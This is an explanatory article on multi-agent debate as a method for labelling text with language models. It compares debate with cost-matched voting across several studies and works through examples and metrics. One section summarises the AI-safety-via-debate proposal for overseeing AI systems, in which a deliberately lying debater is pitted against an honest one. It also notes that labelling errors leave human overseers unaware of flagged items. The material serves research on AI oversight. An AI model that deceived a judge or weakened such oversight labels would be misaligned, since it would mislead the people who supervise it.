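# Debate among language model classifiers and the effect of grounding it in outside sources

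## What is a debate among language model classifiers, and how does it run?

Debate among language model classifiers is a method of labelling text. Several language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, each give the same item a label and their reasons. They then receive one another's answers and may revise their own. After a set number of exchanges, a vote, a formula or another model combines the answers into one label. Researchers usually call the method multi-agent debate. An agent is one language model call, or a series of calls, with its own instructions. It need not have tools or be independent. Five agents are often the same model called five times, which is known as a homogeneous panel.

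Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and found no agreed definition of debate, so they wrote their own. It requires two or more agents to discuss the same task and to be able to put opposing arguments over several rounds. This excludes a single model criticising its own draft, one-way feedback, and pipelines in which each agent does a different part of the job. Fourteen of the studies date from 2023, 57 from 2024 and 70 from 2025, although the search ended in July 2025. Most of this work concerns mathematics and general knowledge, where an answer key exists, but they also list studies that use debate to label fake news, rumours, hate speech, spam, phishing, software flaws, and the safety of other models' output.

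### One claim, five agents

In a constructed example, the item is the claim "The summit of Mount Everest is the point on Earth's surface farthest from Earth's centre", and the possible labels are "supported" and "refuted". The correct label is "refuted" because Earth bulges at the equator, which puts the summit of Chimborazo in Ecuador about two kilometres farther from the centre than Everest's, though it is far lower above sea level.

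| Agent | Round 1 | Reason given in round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | supported, 0.55 | Everest is the highest mountain | refuted, 0.80 |
| B | supported, 0.60 | Everest is the highest mountain; K2 comes second | supported, 0.60 |
| C | supported, 0.55 | The highest point above sea level is probably also the farthest out | refuted, 0.70 |
| D | refuted, 0.95 | Earth bulges at the equator, so Chimborazo's summit is farther out | refuted, 0.95 |
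| E | refuted, 0.90 | Height above sea level and distance from the centre are different things | refuted, 0.90 |

A round is one step in which each agent answers once, and in round 1 no agent sees another's answer. The numbers are the agents' stated confidence, from 0 to 1. A majority vote at this point, which simply takes the most common label, returns "supported" by three to two and is wrong. (The two dissenters are much surer than the three, so a rule that weighed confidence might return "refuted" with no discussion at all.)

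In round 2 each agent receives the other four answers, criticises them and labels the claim again. D and E object that the other three argued about height above sea level, which is irrelevant to the claim. A and C accept the objection and switch labels. B repeats that Everest is the highest mountain and keeps its label. The vote is now four to one for "refuted".

The procedure does not guarantee this ending. D and E could instead have switched to the label their three neighbours agreed on, and the panel would have returned a unanimous wrong label. Or B's version of the question could have spread until all five were discussing which mountain is highest. Both would be cases of drift, which is movement over the rounds away from the question asked, the meaning of the labels, or a correct label.

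### Labels from a prompt

A prompt is the text given to a language model. A labelling prompt contains the item to be labelled, the permitted labels, usually an explanation of what they mean, and a format for the answer. In one task from *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), agents compare two samples of text and choose the more helpful or less harmful one. The prompt lists the samples as options A and B and includes an instruction to put the choice in curly brackets at the end of the answer, so that a program can extract it. The main appeal of labelling by prompt is that the model needs no training on labelled examples.

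A language model generates text by drawing one token (roughly a word or part of one) at a time from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield different labels on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how much the runs vary, and Choi and colleagues kept it high so that copies of one model would differ. Self-consistency uses this variation by sampling one model several times and taking the majority label. It is the obvious alternative to debate that takes less compute, and it differs from debate in that each sample is generated without access to the others.

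A hallucination is a statement presented as fact that neither the sources nor the world supports. If agent D had argued from an invented survey of Chimborazo, its label would have been right but its reason would have been a hallucination. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) tested for hallucinations in short biographies of 524 well-known computer scientists. A single agent scored 66.0% against a prepared list of facts, and debating copies of the same model scored 73.8%. The copies tended to disagree about facts the model was unsure of, and to leave those facts out after reading each other's answers. Debate doesn't filter out an error that every copy makes in this way, because the copies don't disagree about it.

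The other remedy is grounding, which means giving agents outside material and asking them to base their labels on it. It comes in two kinds. Evidence grounding supplies documents about the facts of the item, which here might include an encyclopedia entry on Chimborazo. Definition grounding supplies texts that define the labels, such as a codebook, a content policy or a theory. For the Everest claim, it might be a rule that "supported" requires the claim to hold exactly as worded. Evidence grounding usually uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection and places the passages it finds in the prompt. Faithfulness is the share of an answer's statements that those passages support.

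Of the 151 debate designs that Motger and colleagues counted in the 141 studies they reviewed, only 6.0% drew on outside sources during the debate. Nearly all the rest relied on the models' training and the messages exchanged in the debate.

### How to score the labels

Suppose a panel labels 100 claims, of which 80 are in truth supported and 20 refuted.

| | Panel answers "supported" | Panel answers "refuted" |
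|---|---|---|
| Truly supported | 76 | 4 |
| Truly refuted | 10 | 10 |

Accuracy is the share of labels that are correct. It is 86% here, even though the panel missed half of the false claims. Precision for a label is the share of items given that label for which it is correct. For "refuted", that is 10 of 14, or 71%. Recall is the share of items with that true label that received it, which is 10 of 20, or 50%, for "refuted". The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays close to the lower one. It is 0.59 for "refuted" and 0.92 for "supported".

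Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, with rare labels counting as much as common ones. Here it is 0.75. A panel that always answered "supported" would still reach 80% accuracy, but its macro F1 would be 0.44.

In *Multi-Agent Dialectical Refinement for Enhanced Argument Classification*, Baba and Chudziak (2026) had models sort statements from student essays into major claims, claims and premises. With a plain prompt, one model's F1 scores were 90.6% for major claims, 88.0% for premises and only 57.0% for claims. Its macro F1 was 78.5%, and the low score on claims, the middle category, accounts for most of the shortfall.

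Cohen's kappa measures how much two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce. The formula is κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each labeller kept the same proportions of labels but assigned them at random. For the table above, pₒ is 0.86 and pₑ is 0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.14 = 0.716, so κ is 0.51. Researchers rely on kappa when there is no answer key, as in qualitative coding, where people mark interview passages with themes. Motger and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.70 between the human reviewers who decided which studies to include. A high kappa between two agents is harder to interpret, because copies of one model can agree by making the same mistake.

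An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is correct. For example, nine in ten of the labels it gives with confidence 0.9 should be correct. Calibration can only be measured over many answers, so D's correct answer on the Everest claim, given with confidence 0.95, does not show whether D is well calibrated. A common measure is expected calibration error, which is computed by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

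### The procedure in symbols

Let x be the item, n the number of agents and T the number of rounds. Let gᵢ(t) be agent i's full answer in round t, including its reasons, and yᵢ(t) the label in that answer. Let S(i) be the set of other agents whose answers agent i receives.

1. Independent answers: gᵢ(1) = fᵢ(x)
2. Update, for t = 2, …, T: gᵢ(t) = fᵢ(x, gᵢ(t−1), {gⱼ(t−1) : j ∈ S(i)})
3. Aggregation: y = V(y₁(T), …, yₙ(T))

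Here fᵢ is one draw from agent i's model, so the same inputs can give different outputs. V is the aggregation rule, a fixed formula that turns several labels into one. In the Everest example, n is 5, T is 2, S(i) contains the other four agents, and V is majority vote.

Choi and colleagues describe the same procedure in different notation, and Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) describe nearly the same one in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*. Both papers number the independent answers as round 0, so two rounds of debate in their experiments count as three rounds here.

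With T = 1 there is no second step and the debate becomes a majority vote, so a plain vote is the natural baseline. The most disputed question about the method is whether the second step is worth the extra computation. In round 2 of the example, each of the five agents reads all five answers, including its own, for a total of 25 answers to process, compared with none in round 1. With n agents, each round after the first adds n² answers to process.

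The symbols leave out the wording of the update prompt, which matters. Du and colleagues compared a prompt telling agents to base their answers on the others' opinions with one telling them to treat those opinions as additional advice. Prompts that made agents slower to change their answers led to longer debates and better final answers. The agents tended to go along with one another, which Du and colleagues tentatively attribute to the training of chat models on human feedback. The debates nearly always settled on one answer, though Du and colleagues note that no theory guarantees this.

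V can be a majority vote, a judge's decision, or consensus, the three usual endings that Tillmann (2025) found in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*. A judge is a model that reads the debate and gives the final label. Consensus means that no agent objects to the proposed answer. Some systems add a controller, a model or program that decides whether to debate at all, who speaks, and when to stop or pass the item to someone else. A vote counts only the labels, while a judge can give weight to a good reason that only one agent offers, but can also be persuaded by a bad one.

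### Who reads whom

In the most common design, every agent can read what every other agent writes, as in the Everest example. Motger and colleagues found this in 72.2% of debate designs, including all debates between two agents. They think researchers use it more out of convention than because of evidence, since few studies compare it with other designs.

Sparse designs remove some of the links between agents. *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (Li et al., 2024) describes the panel as a graph, with agents as points and a line between any two that can read each other's last answers. Density is the number of lines divided by the number possible, D = 2E / (n(n − 1)), where E is the number of lines and n is the number of agents. A panel in which all agents can read each other's answers has D = 1. Five agents in a ring have five of ten possible lines, so D = 0.5.

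If the Everest panel is arranged in a ring in the order A to E, agent B reads only A and C, which both answered "supported". B would go through round 2 without seeing the argument about the equator, while A, which is next to E, would see it immediately. A ring therefore reduces reading but makes the outcome depend on where the dissenters sit. Later systems estimate which links are worth keeping. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) argues for the simpler method of assigning each agent distinct peers drawn at random.

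In a centralised design, one agent gathers the others' answers and writes the updated response for each round. Choi and colleagues ran five agents through all three designs on seven benchmarks, using two small models. With two exchanges, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy was 73.8% when every agent read all the others' answers, 73.3% with sparse links and 65.5% with a central agent. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 69.3%, 69.9% and 60.9%. Most of the central design's loss came from arithmetic and school mathematics. The Qwen agents got 76% of simple sums right when they all read each other's answers and 43% when one agent wrote the update. The central agent's mistakes reach all the other agents, and a small model makes many mistakes in that role.

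Other designs assign each debater a side. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023), an affirmative and a negative debater speak in a fixed order. After each exchange, a judge decides whether the debate has produced a solution, and the debate stops if it has. If the debate reaches its limit on exchanges first, the judge extracts an answer from the whole record.

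Baba and Chudziak adapted the idea to labelling. A manager agent estimates a probability for each label and keeps the top two. The program randomly assigns one to a proponent and the other to an opponent, who speak twice each, and a judge then compares the transcript with written definitions of the labels. One essay on student housing contains the words "an apartment is more expensive". The manager took this for a premise, since it sounds like a plain fact, and the proponent defended that label. The opponent pointed out that the following sentences discuss and partly rebut the statement, so the writer is arguing about it rather than using it as a reason. The judge correctly chose "claim".

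On 1,266 statements, the debate reached a macro F1 of 85.7, against 78.5 for one model with a plain prompt. Most of that gain did not require a debate, since a single, stronger model with the judge's definitions and rules but no transcript scored 84.9. On this comparison, the exchange itself added 0.8 of a point overall and 2 points on the difficult "claim" category. Another weakness of the design is that no debater will argue for the correct label if it falls outside the manager's top two.

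Debates differ in how firmly an agent must hold its side. Baba and Chudziak's debaters defend their label to the end. In *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026), two agents debate whether a passage fully supports an answer to a search query. Each begins with an assigned stance but may abandon it after reading the other's reasons. Motger and colleagues describe a fake-news system in which prosecution and defence swap sides between rounds. Assigning sides ensures that an agent states the opposing case, but it also produces opposition on items where there is nothing to dispute.

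Role panels divide the work by function or by expertise. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives the prompts for a panel in which an evidence reader extracts the answer from the supporting text, a sceptic looks for weak reasoning, a verifier checks that proposed answers fit the question, and a synthesizer combines the debate into one reply. Agents without access to the text must rely on their role and on what the others report. Some panels have an advocate, which argues for a label while the sceptic argues against it. Expert panels instead assign agents different areas of expertise. PhishDebate, a detector of fraudulent websites covered in Motger and colleagues' review, has separate agents for the web address, the page code, the content and the brand. For medical questions, Choi and colleagues used agents in the roles of a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician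 and a programmer.

These experts may all be the same model given different instructions. In 81.5% of the designs Motger and colleagues reviewed, every agent ran on the same underlying model, and they cite work in which giving agents different personas was not enough to make them reason differently. Telling a model that it is a doctor adds no medical knowledge. An agent that is given a document the others lack, as the evidence reader is, does bring new information to the debate.

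### What an agent sees, and what masking hides

What an agent reads depends on timing as well as on which agents it is linked to. When all agents answer at the same time, each can read only what was written in previous rounds, but when they take turns, later speakers can also read what earlier ones wrote in the current round. In Motger and colleagues' count, 47.0% of designs are simultaneous and 42.4% are sequential. In sequential designs, the first speaker can anchor the others, and few studies vary the order to find out how much it matters.

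Zargari Marandi (2026), in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, varied what agents could see while holding prompts and models fixed. Three models forecast the effect of 20 economic events on inflation, with five repetitions each, under four arrangements. In the first three, agents saw each other's responses from the current round only, from the previous round only, or not at all. In the fourth, agents saw the previous round, a judge model ranked them, and the lowest-ranked agent did not respond in the next round. Agents that saw the current round referred to their peers most often, though the difference from those that saw the previous round was not statistically significant. Forecasts converged most under the fourth arrangement.

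Part of that narrowing could arise simply because two forecasters have less room to differ than three. More important for labelling, the experiment measured agreement but never compared the forecasts with what happened, so the forecasters may have quickly agreed on wrong answers.

Most debate designs (86.1%) pass messages on word for word, while about a tenth summarise them to save space. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of debate in legal reasoning, shortens the record by showing its three expert personas only the two most recent turns.

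Memory masking hides earlier answers according to their content, unlike sparse links, which hide them according to position. *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (Tian, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses "memories" for the previous round's answers. An agent normally reads all of them. With masking, agents assess each answer between rounds as correct, incorrect or uncertain. The program turns the verdicts into a string of ones and zeros and puts only the answers marked 1 into the next prompt. In symbols, agent i's view changes from M to mᵢ ⊙ M, where M is the list of last round's answers, mᵢ is the string, and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry.

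For the Everest panel, the mask (0, 0, 0, 1, 1) would leave only the answers of D and E, the only two correct ones, so a correct label should follow easily. The mask (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) would delete those two answers. The result depends on whether the model can recognise an error that it, or a copy of it, has just made.

Tian and colleagues justify masking with a simple model in which an agent that reads k wrong answers is right with probability e^(−αk), where α measures how easily wrong answers mislead it. With α = 0.2, three wrong answers lower the probability to 0.55, and removing them restores it to 1. The model favors masking because it assumes that an agent is certain to be right when it reads no wrong answers, and that correct answers have no effect, so deleting one by mistake does no harm.

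The results are more mixed than the theory. A second version of the mask keeps only the answer with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model that wrote it. On a set of competition problems, this version raised the score of a mathematical 7-billion-parameter model by 9.0 points, to 80.2%, but lowered that of QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, from 79.2% to 75.0%. Masking by the agents' own verdicts raised a general 7-billion-parameter model's score by 1.2 points on the same problems and lowered it by 2.8 points on school mathematics. Many of these differences are within the spread between repeated runs. Producing the verdicts also uses extra tokens, whereas the perplexity mask cut token use by about 30%. All of these tests used mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and a label such as "hateful" gives a model much less to check than a sum does.

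### Two origins and two aims

This kind of debate goes back to two papers from May 2023. Du and colleagues had several copies of one model, usually three, answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. They reported gains on arithmetic, school mathematics, chess and factual questions. In some cases the group reached the right answer even though every copy began with a wrong one, which would be impossible with a vote on the first answers. Liang and colleagues addressed a weakness of self-criticism, which is that a model that has settled on an answer seldom produces a new thought when asked to reflect. They tested debate on problems with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a circle rolls once around another with three times its radius, and the model must say how many times the rolling circle turns. Most people and models answer three, but the correct answer is four. On 200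 such questions, GPT-3.5 got 26.0% right alone, 27.5% with self-reflection and 37.0% with debate. GPT-4, a stronger model, got 51.0% right without debate.

An older line of work uses "debate" to mean something else. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game to help people supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult for them to check. Two agents receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The agents are trained to win, and one agent's win is the other's loss. The method depends on the claim that, in such games, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

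Debate has an analogy in the theory of computation. A judge limited to quick calculations can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check, by looking at one proposed solution. The same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is thought to be far larger, by watching two perfect debaters. The intuition is that an amateur can tell which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching a single game, without being able to assess the moves.

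The paper's one experiment was itself a labelling debate. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and a third, the judge, did not. Each debater named a digit, one truthfully and one falsely, and they took turns revealing single pixels of the image to the judge. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six pixels. The liar had to name its digit in advance. When it could change its answer during the debate, the honest debater's success rate fell to 74.4%. The debaters could not forge pixels, a protection that argument in ordinary language lacks.

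The gain of nearly 30 points is weak evidence of what the Everest panel can do, because the two kinds of debate have different aims. Irving and colleagues' debaters knew more than the judge, and the debate passed some of that knowledge to the judge. Du and colleagues' agents all see the same item, usually run on the same model, and are not trained to win. They try to produce a better answer than any of them would give alone. An answer-improving debate succeeds if it beats a vote among the same agents, while an oversight debate succeeds if a weak judge does better with the debate than without it. An oversight debate can even be dropped after training, once the agents have learned to give answers that would hold up in one.

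Researchers continue to work on that version separately. The original theory could require the honest side to do an exponentially long computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) fixed this with protocols in which the honest side succeeds with a feasible amount of work, even against a dishonest side that does far more. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) comes from a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute, a government body.

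Both aims apply to labelling, because much of the practical oversight of AI consists of labels. Moderation systems decide whether a post breaks a rule, and fact-checking systems decide whether a claim is true. Checks on a chat model's output sort replies into safe and unsafe, or supported and invented. No one can read all of this material, so the people in charge see mostly what the labels flag. A panel that misses half of the false claims, like the one in the table above, leaves those people unaware of items they needed to see.

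Labeling errors matter even more in preference data. Developers train chat models on judgments of which of two replies is better, and language models now supply some of those judgments, so the next model can learn any consistent error in them. The comparison task in Choi and colleagues' experiments is of this kind, with 300 pairs of samples and human choices as the correct answers. Random guessing would score 50%. With the two small models, accuracy was between 44% and 54%, whether every agent read all the others, each read only some of them, or one agent wrote the update.

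## Does debate label more accurately than a vote at the same cost?

The Everest panel calls its model ten times to label one claim. If panels like it are right more often than a single answer, the reason may be the discussion or just the extra answers. Suppose a model labels a claim correctly with probability 0.6 on each independent try. Without any discussion, the majority of five tries is correct with probability 0.68, and the majority of nine with probability 0.73. Real gains are usually smaller, because a model that misreads a claim tends to misread it every time, and more votes then make the wrong label more likely to win. Still, comparing a debate with a single answer counts any gain from the extra answers as a gain from debate.

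A fairer opponent is a vote among as many independent answers as the debate's budget would buy. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, a proposed standard for such comparisons, gives a formula for that number. Let K be the number of agents and T the number of rounds. One answer costs c tokens of prompt and ℓ tokens of reply, and a debate pays this K × T times. From round 2 on, each agent also reads the K − 1 replies that the others wrote in the round before, which adds (T − 1)K(K − 1)ℓ tokens. Dividing the total by the cost of one answer gives

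k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r, where r = ℓ / (c + ℓ).

Here r is the share of an answer's cost that comes from the reply. With three agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, k = 6 + 3 = 9, so the debate costs as much as nine independent samples. The Everest panel, with five agents and two rounds, costs as much as 20 samples, and a third round would raise that to 35.

Labelling prompts are often long and the replies short. If a policy and a post take up 900 tokens and the reasons 100, r is 0.1, and the three-agent debate uses only as many tokens as 6.6 samples. However, the formula assumes that agents read only the last round. If they reread the whole transcript, the number of tokens they read grows with the square of the number of rounds. The formula also counts tokens read and tokens written equally, although providers usually charge more for writing, so a debate costs somewhat less than k samples.

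The debate and the vote don't need exactly equal budgets. If a vote with a smaller budget is as accurate as the debate, the debate has shown no gain. A debate can be credited with a gain only when it beats a vote whose budget was at least as large.

### Five agents, seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues took the vote by counting the five answers that the agents gave before any discussion. This is about as little computation as a vote can use, and the debate always used more. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks and, for debate, shows the best of nine variants for each model.

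| Model | One agent | Vote among five | Best debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.05% | 76.91% | 73.77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.03% | 72.42% | 69.90% |

Someone who looked only at the first and last columns would conclude that debate works. But the vote had already gained more than the debate did, for both models. Both of the best debates stopped after two exchanges, and the same designs did worse on average with three or five. (Choi and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model of debate, discussion leaves an agent's expected accuracy unchanged.)

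The averages make debate look worse for labelling than it is, because two of the seven benchmarks test arithmetic and school mathematics. On arithmetic, Qwen's vote was 99% accurate and its best debate 84%. On the other five benchmarks, the model chooses among fixed options, as a classifier does. When all agents read each other for two exchanges, Qwen's debate averages 70.3% on these five against 69.1% for its vote, and Llama's debate averages 64.7% against 66.1%. So debate and voting are about equally accurate on the tasks most like labelling, but debate costs several times as much.

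The results look slightly better for debate on preference labelling, the task closest to practical classification. On the 300 pairs from the HH-RLHF dataset, Llama's best debate matched the human choice 162 times and its vote 149 times. For Qwen, the counts were 152 and 146.

These leads are too small to rely on. Llama's lead is 4.3 percentage points, or 13 of the 300 pairs. The standard error of one score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 300), or about 2.9 points, so the standard error of the difference would be 4.1 points if the two scores came from separate samples. They come from the same pairs, so a paired test could be more sensitive, but the lead would be significant at the 5% level only if one method was right and the other wrong on fewer than about 44 pairs. This debate is also the best of nine variants, and choosing it after seeing the scores inflates its lead. Six of Llama's nine variants beat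 the vote, which is suggestive, but they all label the same pairs with the same model, so their results aren't independent.

Even the winning score of 54% is not clearly better than guessing. The prompt asked which sample was "relatively more helpful and/or harmless" and defined neither word, so the agents had little basis for their arguments. Three GPT-4 agents did a little better on this task, but their vote was more accurate (56.1%) than their debates (54.6% to 55.8%).

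### An audit and a token-matched test

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also re-examined the published tables of nine studies, including that of Choi and colleagues. The tables cover 516 configurations of multi-agent systems, not all of them debates. In 318 cases, the tables allow a comparison with both a single greedy answer (one generated with the randomness turned off) and a baseline that uses several samples. The multi-agent system beat the greedy answer in 123 of these cases, but in 53 of those 123 it did not beat the sampled baseline.

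The multi-agent systems averaged 4.2 points lower than baselines that used several samples or were matched on a resource such as thinking tokens, and they scored no higher than the baseline in 74% of 474 comparisons. The gap was 5.1 points for the sampled baselines and 1.2 points for the matched ones. The multi-agent systems averaged lower in eight of the nine studies. They averaged 2.0 points higher in the ninth, which compares systems at roughly similar cost by reading values off published curves.

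These averages describe only nine chosen papers, not the whole field. Six of the nine set out to be sceptical audits, and one paper supplies 180 of the 516 configurations. The audit is good evidence that the choice of baseline can reverse a result, but weaker evidence of how often debate loses.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi then ran a test that measured token counts. Llama 3.1 8B used several methods to answer 250 hard multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU-Pro.

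| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer | 40.8% | 1,172 |
| Debate, five agents, three rounds | 56.7% | 19,571 |
| The same, with messages about other questions | 55.0% | 19,144 |
| Vote among 16 samples | 58.1% | 13,982 |

The debate was 16 points more accurate than a single answer but slightly less accurate than a vote that used fewer tokens. The 95% interval for its gap to the vote runs from −6.5 to +3.5 points, which rules out a large advantage for debate but not a small one. Counting the debaters' first-round answers would have used 78% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy by an estimated 0.8 of a point, a difference that could also be due to chance. In the placebo in the third row, agents received messages about unrelated questions. Its accuracy was within two points of the real debate's, so the content of the messages seems to have mattered little.

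The methods differed most in how often they were unanimously wrong. The debate ended with every agent giving the same wrong answer on 41 of 250 questions (16.4%), compared with 6 of 250 (2.4%) for five independent samples. If a person checks only the items on which agents disagree, these are the errors that go unchecked. Nearly all errors from the independent samples came with at least one dissenting vote, but many errors from the debate did not. Debate also produces more unanimous answers overall, both right and wrong, so these figures do not give the chance that a particular unanimous label is wrong.

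### Twenty-three models against nine samples

A result from one or two models may not hold for others. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) repeated the comparison with 23 open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) of 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, producing nine answers. The control took the majority of nine independent answers from the same model. Each task had 100 questions.

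| Task | One agent | Debate | Vote among nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic questions (MMLU) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Commonsense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Average | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

The only statistically significant difference is on commonsense questions, where the vote was more accurate. Both methods generated nine answers, but the debaters also had to read a growing transcript, so the debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as the vote and took 1.6 times as long. With the same number of tokens, the vote could have used about 30 samples.

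In ten teams made up of different models, accuracy rose from 84.6% in round 1 to 87.2% in round 2, then stayed flat through round 5. The first exchange therefore improved on a vote among the initial answers. In the main comparison, though, a larger vote that used as many answers as the debate was at least as accurate.

A common suggestion for improving debate is to mix models, since different models make different mistakes. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's debate with a vote among nine independent samples from the same three models. The debates averaged 88.4% accuracy and the votes 89.4%, and debate also did worse on a second set of questions. With teams of five agents drawn from four models, debate and voting were equally accurate overall. Debate was significantly more accurate in one arrangement, by 2.8 points, when these five-agent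 teams included the weakest model twice and answered academic questions. With so many arrangements tested, this one result could easily be luck.

The mixed teams often beat their best member, sometimes by ten points or more, but a vote among the same models gained even more. Someone with several models available could start by having each one label the item and counting the votes, which takes less compute than a debate.

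Assigning personalities to the debaters made debate less accurate. The researchers wrote 50 unconventional personas, including a Zen master who speaks in riddles, and gave each debater a different one. Three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on school mathematics and 7.3 points on commonsense questions, compared with plain debate. Trios with the most varied personas lost less accuracy. Because the personas had nothing to do with the tasks, the result is stronger evidence against adding personalities for their own sake than against giving debaters roles that divide up the work.

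### Revising alone

A vote uses the extra computation for more first attempts. Having each agent review its own answer instead tests more directly whether seeing the other agents' answers helps. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), Bertalanič and Fortuna gave ten copies of a model three rounds on a problem. In the debate condition, each agent saw the other nine answers from the previous round. In the control, each agent received the same kind of instruction to revise but saw only its own previous answer. Both conditions ended with a vote among the ten.

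| Benchmark and model | One answer | Debate | Revising alone | Tokens, debate | Tokens, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 17,401 | 6,170 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 28,631 | 12,831 |
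| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 18,723 | 7,009 |

GSM-Hard contains school mathematics problems with awkwardly large numbers, and MMLU-Hard contains difficult multiple-choice questions in physics, mathematics, logic, econometrics and accounting. On GSM-Hard, debate more than doubled Qwen's score compared with a single answer, but agents that never saw each other's work scored slightly higher than debate with less than a third of the tokens.

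Revising alone scored higher than debate in all six rows, although the differences for Llama are small and could be due to chance. In a third condition, agents read reasoning about unrelated problems. Qwen scored 63.2% on GSM-Hard this way, significantly more than in the real debate. Bertalanič and Fortuna point out that the unrelated reasoning could still have carried useful arithmetic or formatting, but nine answers to the actual problem should have helped more than nine answers to other problems.

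### Answers lost in processing

Some published differences between debate and voting come from the program that extracts the labels, which can miss a correct one. Choi and colleagues scored Qwen on school mathematics with two extraction methods. With the method from Du and colleagues' original debate work, debate scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0%. When agents had to put the final answer in curly brackets, debate scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%. Some of the advantage that early papers reported for debate may therefore have come from producing answers that the program could read.

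Debate can also score too low because its transcript grows every round and can fill the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. Five of the models that Ferreira and colleagues tested write very long reasoning, and their transcripts left no room for an answer. The scorer counted these blanks as errors. In one comparison, debate trailed sampling by 1.84 points, but the gap shrank to 0.06 when the researchers reran the affected cases with a larger window.

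A similar problem may explain the most striking result in Bertalanič and Fortuna's study, Ministral's fall to 20.7%. Their token counts appear to cover only the third round. If so, Ministral's debaters averaged about 338 tokens each on GSM-Hard, where the limit was 350. The final answer had to come after the reasoning, so many replies were probably cut off before reaching it. On MMLU-Hard, where the limit was 1,024 tokens, Ministral's debate trailed by only 3.3 points. Comparisons of these methods on a labelling task should count blank and unreadable answers separately from wrong labels.

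### A system that reports a large gain

The result most favourable to debate comes from a classification task. *MABPD* (Joshi, Dhyani and colleagues, 2026) labelled 4,121 news sentences as biased or neutral, with expert labels as the answer key. Three agents running on Llama 3.3 70B examined each sentence. One looked for biased wording, one for quotable evidence and one for framing (the angle from which the sentence presents its subject). Fixed rules decided the clear cases, and the rest went to a "structured argument debate".

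The full system reached an F1 score of 86.2 for the "biased" label, compared with 76.9 without the debate module and 67.6 for a single agent. On the standard 1,000-sentence test set, removing the module lowered the score by 10.6 points instead of 9.3. Differences this large on thousands of sentences are not sampling error.

They may not be the effect of discussion either. In the debate module, each agent submits a label, up to five quotations, a confidence and an objection that it expects. The published protocol describes no round in which agents read these arguments and revise their labels. A formula gives each agent a weight,

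weight = role × confidence × evidence,

where the role is 0.5 for the bias agent and 0.25 for each of the others. The evidence factor for the label "biased" is 0 with no quotation, 0.6 with one, 0.85 with two and 1 with three or more. For "neutral" it is 0.6 without a quotation and 1 with one.

Suppose the bias agent answers "biased" with confidence 0.8 and two quotations, while the other two agents answer "neutral" with confidence 0.7 and no quotations. The bias agent's weight is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.34, and the others' weights are 0.25 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.105 each. "Biased" wins with 62% of the total weight, although a simple majority vote would have chosen "neutral". If the program can't find the quotations in the sentence, the bias agent's weight falls to zero and "neutral" wins. The method is therefore a weighted vote with a check on evidence. In the harder conflicts, another model, the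 arbitrator, reads the arguments.

The full system was compared with systems that used less time and fewer tokens. It took 16.5 seconds per article, against 4.5 seconds without the debate module, and used about 8,200 tokens, against about 1,200 for the single agent. With the same number of tokens, the single agent could have voted among nearly seven samples. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a majority vote over the same agents' outputs, which they call the most informative next comparison.

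The pattern of errors suggests another possible explanation, that the fixed rules alone labeled too few sentences as biased. Without the module, the system found 65.6% of the biased sentences, and 93.1% of those it flagged were biased. With the module, it found 85.2%, but precision fell to 87.2%. A lower threshold might have recovered some of the same sentences without more model calls.

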